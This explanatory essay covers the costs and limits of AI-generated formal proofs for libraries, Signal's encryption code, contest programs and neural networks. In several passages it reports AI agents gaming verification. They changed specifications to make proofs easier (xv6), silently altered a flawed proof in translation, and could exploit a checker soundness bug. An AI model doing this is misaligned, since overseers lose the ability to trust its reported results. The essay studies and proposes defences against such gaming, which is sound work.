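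A test like this is close to a theorem. A single run shows that the program exits normally on one input, and the theorem extends this to every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved such theorems for 239 entry points, for all inputs under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could not cover that many inputs, since trying every six-byte input alone would take almost nine years at a million inputs a second.

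Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* describes using a similar idea to translate 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. A program worked out from each original statement what a correct translation had to satisfy. AI models translated 97% of the statements and proved the translations correct without help. People spent about two days on six very hard ones, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the job would have taken a person three months by hand, so AI cut the human labour by a factor of about 30. In both projects, the specifications took little extra work because someone had already written the tests or the textbook.

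### When a proof fails

Suppose, for example, that a library reads messages in which the first byte gives the length of a name, and copies the name into a 64-byte buffer. The compiled program copies the name in a short loop that loads a byte, stores it, moves to the next position and jumps back. To prove that no store lands outside the buffer, Claude needs a loop invariant, such as "the number of bytes copied so far is less than the length, and the length is at most 64".

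If the program rejects longer names before it reaches the loop, the second half of the invariant follows from that check. If the programmer forgot the check, Claude knows only that the length is at most 255, the largest number one byte can hold. The proof then fails for lengths from 65 to 255, so a message with a 65-byte name should break the program. Someone can run the program on that message, add the missing check, compile it again and finish the proof.

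A fuzzer would find this bug almost at once, since most random lengths are over 64. But if the program went wrong for only one value of a four-byte field, a random input would trigger the bug about once in 4.3 billion tries. The proof would still get stuck, because it has to cover every value. A stuck proof can also mean that Claude chose a poor invariant, as happened several times with xv6, so an input that crashes the program is much better evidence of a bug.

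OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian open-source news site, says the project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In calculating the cost of a verified system, these fixes count as avoided losses, and most of the benefit goes to the libraries' users.

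AI models can also find bugs without proving anything about the program that people run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a run in which the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which things happen. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proofs are about a model of the code. The library proofs leave less room for a mismatch between model and code because they are about the compiled instructions, although they still rely on models of the processor and of Linux.

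### What the library proofs cover

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, over 1,000 times as many as people wrote for seL4. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C compiles to three to five instructions, that is 100 to 165 lines of proof per line of C, somewhat below xv6's 190. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. The larger figure may include drafts and failed attempts.

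A computer can check all 180 million lines of proof, though nobody will read them. Rocq took 81 minutes to check the 1.6 million lines of proof for xv6 on a 24-core machine. At that speed, a 600,000-line proof would take about half an hour, and the whole collection would take a little over six days, or a few hours on 40 machines.

The earlier projects also allow a very rough price estimate. At list prices, SafeJIT's tokens cost about 0.8 cents per line of proof, and xv6's about 7 cents. At those rates, the tokens for a 600,000-line proof would cost between $5,000 and $43,000. They could cost less if programs containing the same standard C functions shared the proofs about them. Experts' time would be an additional cost. The Anthropic post has 15 authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich from the xv6 project. If each had spent three months on the 123 libraries, their time would cost about $520,000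 at seL4's 2014 labour rate, or $4,200 per library.

For that money, a library gets a limited guarantee:

- It applies only to code that the fuzz test can reach. A function that no entry point calls could still contain any bug at all.
- The proofs leave out threads, so they don't rule out errors that arise when two parts of a program run at once. They also leave out dynamic linking, the usual way of joining a program to its libraries when it starts, and hardware that misbehaves.
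- They are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most servers and personal computers use other kinds.

The last of these limits may not last long. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and many servers. Leip's team at Zellic, a security company, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, so the model of the processor is harder to write, but every later proof can reuse it. Proofs are harder to reuse on a different processor, which is why SafeJIT needed a second proof for its second processor.

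What a proof guarantees about a library's behaviour depends on the test. Some fuzz tests compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. Proving that this assertion never fails shows that the compression loses no data. Without such an assertion, the proof guarantees only that the library doesn't crash.

The same project included two proofs of correct behaviour. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. Python is usually defined by the behaviour of CPython, its standard interpreter, so the team checked the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 mismatches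 were known edge cases.

Verifying an existing program has a major commercial advantage over rewriting it, because the program doesn't get slower. Langley's Lean decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one, but a library with a proof about its compiled code runs as fast as before, and the companies that use it don't have to replace anything. Apart from bug fixes, the only added cost is that of the proof.

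### Verifying a whole software collection

Theorem has reportedly priced a much larger project, verifying the Nix collection of open-source packages, at about $220,000 for OpenSSL alone and about $134 million for 95% of the collection's machine code by the end of 2027. Both figures are forecasts from a company that would presumably like to do the work, and the larger one assumes that AI capability will double every two months.

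That assumption does most of the work. Suppose each doubling halves the price of verifying a given piece of code. In the 14 months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2027, there is time for seven doublings at the assumed pace, which would make proofs 128 times cheaper. If capability doubles every six months instead, proofs become only five times cheaper. The effect on the total depends on when the work takes place:

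| Schedule | Total if capability doubles every 2 months | Total if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of code each month | $134 million | about $325 million |
| All the code at the very end | $134 million | about $3.4 billion |

A sensible planner would put off verifying most of the code until proofs were cheap, so the true figure for the slower pace is probably well above $325 million. The planner could also wait until April 2030, when seven doublings at six months each would be complete. The work would then cost about the same as in the original forecast, but it would be more than two years late.

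Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL, cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if the estimated price of a proof for OpenSSL is several times too low, it is small by comparison, and a proof of memory safety at $1 million would have been a bargain for the industry as a whole. It is less obviously a bargain for any one company, because a company that pays for the proof also protects its competitors. If the companies share the cost, none of them is at a disadvantage, and a company that pays alone is at only a small one.

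### A dollar a proof

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports actual costs for smaller programs. Agents proved 1,325 theorems for $1,792, or $1.35 each. The theorems come from VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 programming-contest problems, each with a correct Rust program and an expert-reviewed specification. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers, translated the programs and specifications into Lean. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote the proofs that Lean's automation couldn't find.

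One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a whole number. The program keeps two numbers, the digits still to be processed and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), and finally (0, 321). The specification defines the right answer with a simple recursive function. The agent's invariant was that this function gives the right answer from every pair the loop reaches. When no digits are left, the function returns the result so far, so that result must be right. The agent found the invariant by itself and wrote about 150 lines of proof in two minutes.

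Three agents working in parallel produced all 1,325 proofs in about 35 hours. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven of the 40 checks allowed. The median proof cost $0.87 in the easiest group of problems and $2.63 in the hardest.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model wrote an acceptable proof for only 14% of the problems, with a single attempt at each and in Verus, a different verification tool. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 (36%) at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Better models explain part of the improvement, and being able to read the error messages and try again explains at least as much. Opus 5.5 could also have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, since they were already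 public, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

### Cheap models and dear ones

Serbanuta and colleagues also gave ten of the theorems to nine models at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows how many theorems each model proved and the average price per success.

| Model | Proved, medium effort | Price each | Proved, maximum effort | Price each |
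|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | $4.71 | 10 of 10 | $7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | $1.43 | 10 of 10 | $3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 10 | $0.94 | 10 of 10 | $2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | $0.48 | 10 of 10 | $1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 8 | – | 0 of 9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | $2.21 | 10 of 10 | $2.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | $1.00 | 10 of 10 | $1.32 |
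| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | $0.40 | 10 of 10 | $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | – | 8 of 10 | $0.22 |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the models, but the price differences are large. Fable 5.1 costs about 12 times as much per proof as GPT-6.1 Sol, and a customer gains nothing by paying more, because any proof of a theorem that passes Lean's check is as good as any other. A developer can therefore use the cheapest model that succeeds, whereas a buyer of ordinary code might reasonably pay more for a better model in the hope of fewer hidden mistakes.

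The table also gives some idea of how fast prices are falling. A proof from GPT-6.1 Sol costs 60% less than one from GPT-6 Sol. Haiku 4.5, the older of Anthropic's two small models, proved none of the theorems at any setting, but its successor proved them all at medium effort and above, for about 50 cents each.

A developer can save more by trying a cheap model first. In a second run of the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Luna attempted every theorem and Opus 5.5 took over only where Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus the other 179, for a recorded total of $643, which is 64% less than Opus alone had cost. About a sixth of Luna's sessions have no recorded cost, but raising the whole bill in proportion would bring it only to about $764. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of three, partly because of abandoned attempts and technical interruptions. That delay is unlikely to matter to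 a company that releases software weekly.

### Why the prices don't multiply

Multiplying $1.35 by the number of theorems in a large project probably gives far too low an estimate of its cost. The study of seL4-related proofs by Matichuk and colleagues covered 15,018 lemmas, which would cost about $20,000 at that price. The reported estimate for having machines prove all of seL4's goals is $0.9 million to $1.8 million, 45 to 90 times as much. The two totals may not count quite the same statements, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Lemmas about a kernel probably cost more to prove because each can depend on hundreds of definitions, while a contest problem is a short program that a model can read in full. In the xv6 project, most of the bill was for rereading text.

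The estimate is also not obviously lower than the cost of a human-written proof. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years, or about $1.5 million at the 2014 rate. But the proof had grown from 165,000 handwritten lines to 500,000 by 2016, so machines would probably still be cheaper per line.

Success rates are just as hard to scale up to large proofs. A system presented in 2026 at OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems, reportedly proved 77.6% of seL4's theorems. But a large theorem is proved only when all the lemmas it depends on are proved. If a theorem needed ten lemmas, and the system had an independent 77.6% chance of proving each one, it would prove all ten only 8% of the time. Someone would have to prove the remaining lemmas by hand, and those would probably be the hardest.

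Most importantly, people had already written the statements to be proved. Much of the seL4 team's work went into finding out which invariants were true and useful. A machine that proves the same lemmas again starts with the ones that survived that work, so it doesn't have to rule out statements that are false or not useful. Repairing the garbage collector CertiGC, for example, depended on finding a new invariant. A test that gave a model that invariant and asked for a proof would leave out that step.

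VeriContest is a fairer test in this respect, since the agents had to find the invariants themselves, but the programs were short and the agents received their overall specifications in advance. The $1,792 doesn't include the work of writing those specifications. If an expert spent an hour on each of the 1,007 problems, the specifications would cost about $80,000 at seL4's 2014 labour rate, or 44 times as much as the proofs. At ten minutes each, they would still cost seven times as much. Models can write specifications too, but less reliably. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from the problem descriptions, it got 48% right at the first attempt, and it produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 5% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, whose specifications have to be written from scratch.

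Tolmach and Klaus conclude from their own work that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They sell help with both, but the prices here also support their conclusion. An AI company can use existing fuzz tests to get proofs that the libraries in its product don't crash. But no fuzz test or benchmark contains the rule that its invoice assistant must never make a large payment without a human signature, so somebody has to write that rule correctly.

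## The Signal proof and the cost of specifications

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. People guided and approved the specifications, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks and covers a handshake, a kind of program that Project Everest had not finished verifying after nine years. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first proof to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The team had a head start because other researchers had already verified parts of Signal without AI.

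### From Signal's promises to machine code

The proof covers two parts of Signal. The PQXDH handshake lets two people agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing that key as they exchange messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a VPNLab news article, reports ten theorems. One establishes forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key today can't read earlier messages. Another establishes post-compromise security, which means protection returns after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. Ordinary tests could easily miss a violation of either property. For example, if the program never deleted its old keys, every message would still arrive correctly encrypted, but forward secrecy would be lost.

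The team compiled libsignal, Signal's core library, with the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting ARM machine code. Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and people reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then looked for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirmed it against the approved specification.

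This gatekeeping stops agents from making a proof easier by changing its specification, as they sometimes did with xv6. If an agent alters a statement in AlphaProof Code, its proof doesn't count because it proves the wrong theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The summary of Google DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", so the lines may have been counted differently. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) puts the code at 560 kilobytes. If that is all machine code, it comes to about 140,000 ARM instructions of four bytes each, or about 46 lines of proof per instruction. One of the programs in the 123-library project needed 33 lines per instruction.

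The team verified only a small command-line tool linked with libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs don't cover the phone apps, group chats, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use, and they assume that the basic encryption routines are sound. Most of the message guarantees apply to attackers with ordinary computers. For an attacker with a future quantum computer, the team proved only that the handshake stays secret, and did so in a simpler model that assumes nobody can decrypt anything without the key.

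The proof revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered, so there were no bug fixes to count as avoided losses when calculating the cost of verification. Signal mainly gained confidence.

### How long 26,000 lines take to read

The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines that people have to check themselves. These lines are the security specifications and the model of what each ARM instruction does.

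The table shows what reading them would cost at seL4's 2014 labour rate of about $79 an hour. The reading speeds are assumptions. A hundred lines an hour allows 36 seconds for each line, which seems reasonable for an expert reading definitions that all depend on each other.

| Lines read per hour | Hours | Working weeks | One reader | Two independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52 | 1.3 | $4,100 | $8,200 |
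| 100 | 260 | 6.5 | $20,500 | $41,000 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 32.5 | $103,000 | $205,000 |

The cost of the proofs is harder to estimate. VPNLab reports that Google told *Wired* the method is computationally demanding, but it gives no figure. At the token prices per line of proof estimated for SafeJIT and xv6, 6.5 million lines would cost between $52,000 and $455,000. The paper has nine authors, and if all of them worked on nothing else for the four weeks, their time would add about $114,000. This excludes the time spent building AlphaProof Code.

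So proving probably cost 2.5 to 22 times as much as a careful reading at 100 lines an hour. If proofs became ten times cheaper, the tokens would cost $5,200 to $45,500, and the reading would still cost $20,500.

Reviewers may also have had to read more than the trusted lines. The agents flagged roughly 1% of their output for human review. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, it is 65,000 lines, two and a half times the number of trusted lines. But the ARM model doesn't have to be read again for the next program, so a second project on the same processor would require less reading.

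Data on actual review times are rare. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for Accord, a system in which language models write both specifications and proofs for C libraries. Accord proved memory safety for 259 functions in seven test cases, and human review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case. Even if every case had taken eight hours, review would have averaged 13 minutes, or about $17, per function. The reviewers also noticed an odd restriction on the order of calls in one specification, and when they looked into it they found that a cryptographic library could read past the end of a buffer. But most of these specifications concern only memory safety, which means much the same thing in every program. Reviewing a specification of what a program is supposed to do would take longer.

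Mathematicians have run into the same problem with AI-written proofs, and some have put off reading the definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

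### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can pass the checker and guarantee almost nothing. In Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, a programmer states what a function must achieve in an "ensures" clause. Without one, the verifier still checks that the function finishes and doesn't misuse memory, but not that its answer is correct.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with one published method for generating verified code. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions to each of 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 solutions. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned a function or condition defined in the separate specification.

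The 1.9% is a rough measure because the test only checks for a named condition. It rejects a good clause such as "the result is twice *x*" if the programmer wrote it out directly, and it accepts a named condition that is always true. The 94.7% is stronger evidence, though it may reflect the method more than the model. The example in the method's prompt had no ensures clause either, and Claude may have copied its form. In either case, a company that advertised a 99% verification rate on this basis would mislead its customers, even though the figure would be accurate.

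Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose proof doesn't mention the specification. This requirement helped, but 11.5% of the system's fully verified solutions to a set of basic exercises and 14.8% of those to harder contest problems still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or the translation into Rust could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause.

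Proof attempts tend to expose specifications that guarantee too much, but not those that guarantee too little. Li and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a function counts the entries in a list, and its specification guarantees the right count for every list. The proof fails because a long enough list would overflow the counter, so someone has to add a limit on the length. In the second, a function adds an entry to a list, and its specification guarantees only that the result is a list. The proof succeeds, but programs that use the function have no guarantee about what the list contains.

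AI models also make mistakes when they translate a requirement into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the statement became true only because its condition could never be met. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% preserved the original meaning.

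Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the proofs themselves can change when translated into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true fact about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The proof factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without noting the change and produced a valid proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean version.

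These mismatches cast doubt only on the written argument, not on the theorem that Lean checked. They matter less for verified programs than for mathematics papers, because a software developer seldom cares whether a proof follows the English sketch, but does care whether the formal statement is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a translator that always works, but it doesn't show that ordinary business rules are hard to translate.

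### Mistakes in the checker

The proof checker can also be wrong. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, which let it accept a proof of something false, and de Moura published a postmortem in August 2026. Such bugs matter more when agents write the proofs. A person who proves that 0 equals 1 will probably suspect the software, but an agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof has a reason to exploit the bug.

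Some projects also rely on software outside the kernel. To save time, Lean can run a compiled program and accept its answer without having the kernel check each step. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used this shortcut for a very large calculation. While testing the shortcut, the researchers compiled a toy checker from an outdated definition, and Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction. They reran about half of the selected batches of the real calculation with a slower method that doesn't use the compiled library, and then produced another proof in which the kernel checks everything.

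Errors of this sort are fairly easy to guard against. Lean users can already check a proof with a second, independently written kernel, such as nanoda or lean4lean. A false proof would then pass only if both kernels had the same flaw. Running the second kernel takes only computer time, although a large proof may need a large computer. The Xena post reports that a first attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

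### Testing a specification

A second kernel can't check a specification, but there are other ways to test one. Google DeepMind's team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each buggy version violated one of the security theorems. A theorem that required nothing would have held for the buggy versions too. Two bugs are a small sample, and they provide little evidence about the theorems that neither version violated.

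A developer can do the same with invented faults. In the assistant that pays invoices, for example, the developer could delete the line that requests a human signature. If agents can still prove the payment rule, the rule is wrong. Each trial uses some tokens but little human time.

Other tests look for particular faults, such as contradictory assumptions. The check in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. This could catch the statement about 3^*x* = 5. The researchers added the check after a theorem with contradictory assumptions had passed a review of whether it matched the original. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 and notes that commercial verification tools now routinely do something similar.

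VeriContest, the benchmark of programming-contest problems, turns the specification into a program and checks whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's full set of checks to 1,316 of their solutions that were verified and had passed the hidden tests, and only 41% passed. Most of the rest were apparently correct programs with a proof of something other than what the problem asked for.

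Reusing specifications also reduces the work. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using Lean proofs to check new encryption code against specifications taken from published standards. Once experts have checked such a specification, developers can reuse it for every later version of the code, including versions tuned for other processors.

### Will specifications become the main cost?

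There is a good case that specifications will continue to take little work. The seL4 team spent half a person-year on its two specifications and 11 person-years on the proofs. Specifications can also come from existing material, as they did for the 123 libraries and for the textbook translation by Theorem. Where no such material exists, AI models can write the first draft, so people only have to read it.

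Tolmach and Klaus, who see specifications as the new bottleneck, stress how much people have to decide before they can verify anything. For a queue that several programs share, for example, people have to decide whether entries must come out in order, what happens when memory runs out, and which operations another program may interrupt. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered, which seems inconsistent with the half a person-year in the project's records.

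Much of the disagreement is about which work to count as specification. The half a person-year covers writing the specifications down. The team had also spent two person-years on the Haskell prototype, where it worked out most of what the kernel should do. Proofs would have to become 22 times cheaper to cost less than the specifications if the prototype is left out, but only 4.4 times cheaper if it is included, and by the earlier estimate the xv6 proofs already cost about a sixth as much per line as seL4's. But a developer who skips verification also has to design the product, so only part of those two person-years counts toward the tax.

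Proofs also still take human time. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a programming language for digital contracts. The work took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. He was using models from early 2026, and the agents on the Signal project needed much less help.

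An AI company could probably afford to have an expert read the specification for its own product. If each weekly release added 100 lines, reading them would take one expert about an hour a week and cost $4,100 a year. Deciding what those lines should require could cost far more. If three people spent two days on it for every release, they would use 312 working days a year, at a cost of about $197,000. Rules about harm in the outside world would take longer to decide. A competitor without proofs has to answer some of the same questions, but it can release a feature first and settle the unusual cases when customers complain.

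## Proofs about neural networks themselves

A company could verify all the ordinary code around an AI model and still have proved nothing about the model's answers, because those come from a neural network. A network is a kind of program that turns inputs into outputs by fixed, very simple arithmetic. But nobody designed the calculation; training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies and adds. A large network has billions of them.

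Engineers prove properties of a kernel one function at a time, drawing on the programmer's reasons for writing the code that way. They can't do this with a trained network because it has no functions to work through. Slides from a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute describe proofs about networks as infeasible in a proof assistant, because networks are massive and have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents".

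Most networks also lack a specification. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately write of a network's "properties" rather than its specification. The most studied property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input, within a radius ε, if changing each of the input's numbers by at most ε never changes the predicted class. The class need not be correct, and the property covers only inputs close to one example.

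### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a tiny network scores invoices using two numbers, *a* and *b*, and flags an invoice if the score is above 1:

h₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

h₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

score = h₁ − h₂

The two neurons, h₁ and h₂, each apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the neurons give 5 and 1, so the score is 4 and the network flags the invoice. Local robustness with radius 1 means that the network also flags every invoice with *a* between 2 and 4 and *b* between 1 and 3.

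The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 3 and 7, and so does h₁. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least 3 − 3 = 0, which isn't enough to prove that it stays above 1. This bound is too low because h₁ is 3 only when *a* is 2, and h₂ is 3 only when *a* is 4.

A better method keeps the formulas. Since *a* + *b* is never negative here, h₁ is *a* + *b*. The other neuron's output bends at zero, but over this range it never rises above the straight line ¾(*a* − *b* + 1). Subtracting that line from *a* + *b* proves robustness, because it shows that the score is at least ¼*a* + 1¾*b* − ¾, which is never less than 1.5.

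Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If *a* is at least *b*, the score is 2*b*, which is at least 2. If *a* is smaller than *b*, h₂ is zero and the score is *a* + *b*, which is more than 4. So the true minimum is 2.

Bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose every layer of a network computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with constants added so that no neuron goes below zero. Two layers turn *a* and *b* into 2*a* and 2*b* plus constants, so the true ranges double every two layers. The calculated ranges double every layer, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. Keeping the formulas avoids this loss, but it adds an error at every neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and later layers can magnify those errors.

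Splitting removes the errors, but each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 uncertain neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The best current tools therefore combine the two methods, calculating bounds and splitting only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

### Collision avoidance

The classic test is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a prototype that uses 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, people can write sensible rules about them. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

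Four of these ten rules apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and that some cases never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every case within a 116-second limit. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now presents the check as a worked example for users of the company's commercial software.

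In 47 of the 186 cases, the tools found an input that breaks the rule. A better prover can't help in those cases because the statement to be proved is false, so someone has to change the network.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such rules is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on a huge family of other hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. But that limit concerns the worst case. The competition includes 100 3-SAT problems rewritten as networks, in which a particular output reaches 1 only if the input solves the problem. Four tools solved all 100, which have up to 100 variables.

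### What the tools could prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 94% of them. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
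| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; a larger input gives a larger output | 111 seconds | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, with one or more pixels changing | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

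A network's number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the competition's transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify just 60–62% of images correctly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) already included both kinds of network, so the largest network in the competition did not grow in 2026.

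The sentence classifiers come closest to a verified chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools check that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box that contains the sentence's known paraphrases. The property failed in 662 of the 1,080 cases, or 61%. Where it holds, the proof covers a classifier with 128 hidden neurons but not the language model that produces its input.

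Researchers have begun to calculate bounds for real language models, though only old and small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does so for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It also reports a trial on the 355-million-weight version, where each sample took about 45 minutes. It certifies 41% of the cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Its results for more than one layer are weaker than a full proof because they depend on an error term that was estimated from samples and then increased for safety.

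The certified radius is also tiny. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the certificates cover only changes to these numbers that are 3–7% as large as the change from one token to the nearest alternative, so they don't guarantee that the model would behave the same way if a user replaced a single word.

The tools' answers also require more trust than a proof in Lean or Rocq, because a network verifier is a large program that usually reports a verdict without a proof that anyone can check separately. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other tool. But it made ten errors elsewhere, and the transformer set leaves out most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to notice.

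Most of these tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds at every step, which can change the result when a score is very close to the threshold. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) presents a verified program that checks such proofs.

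### Accuracy lost in training

Bounds are much tighter on networks that researchers train to be easy to verify. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on the training examples, while certified training also reduces the worst error that the calculated bounds allow for inputs near each example. In the invoice network, certified training would favour weights that compute 2*b* directly over weights that add *a* in one neuron and subtract it in another, because the simple range calculation is exact for 2*b*. But certified training also rules out many weights that would have classified more examples correctly.

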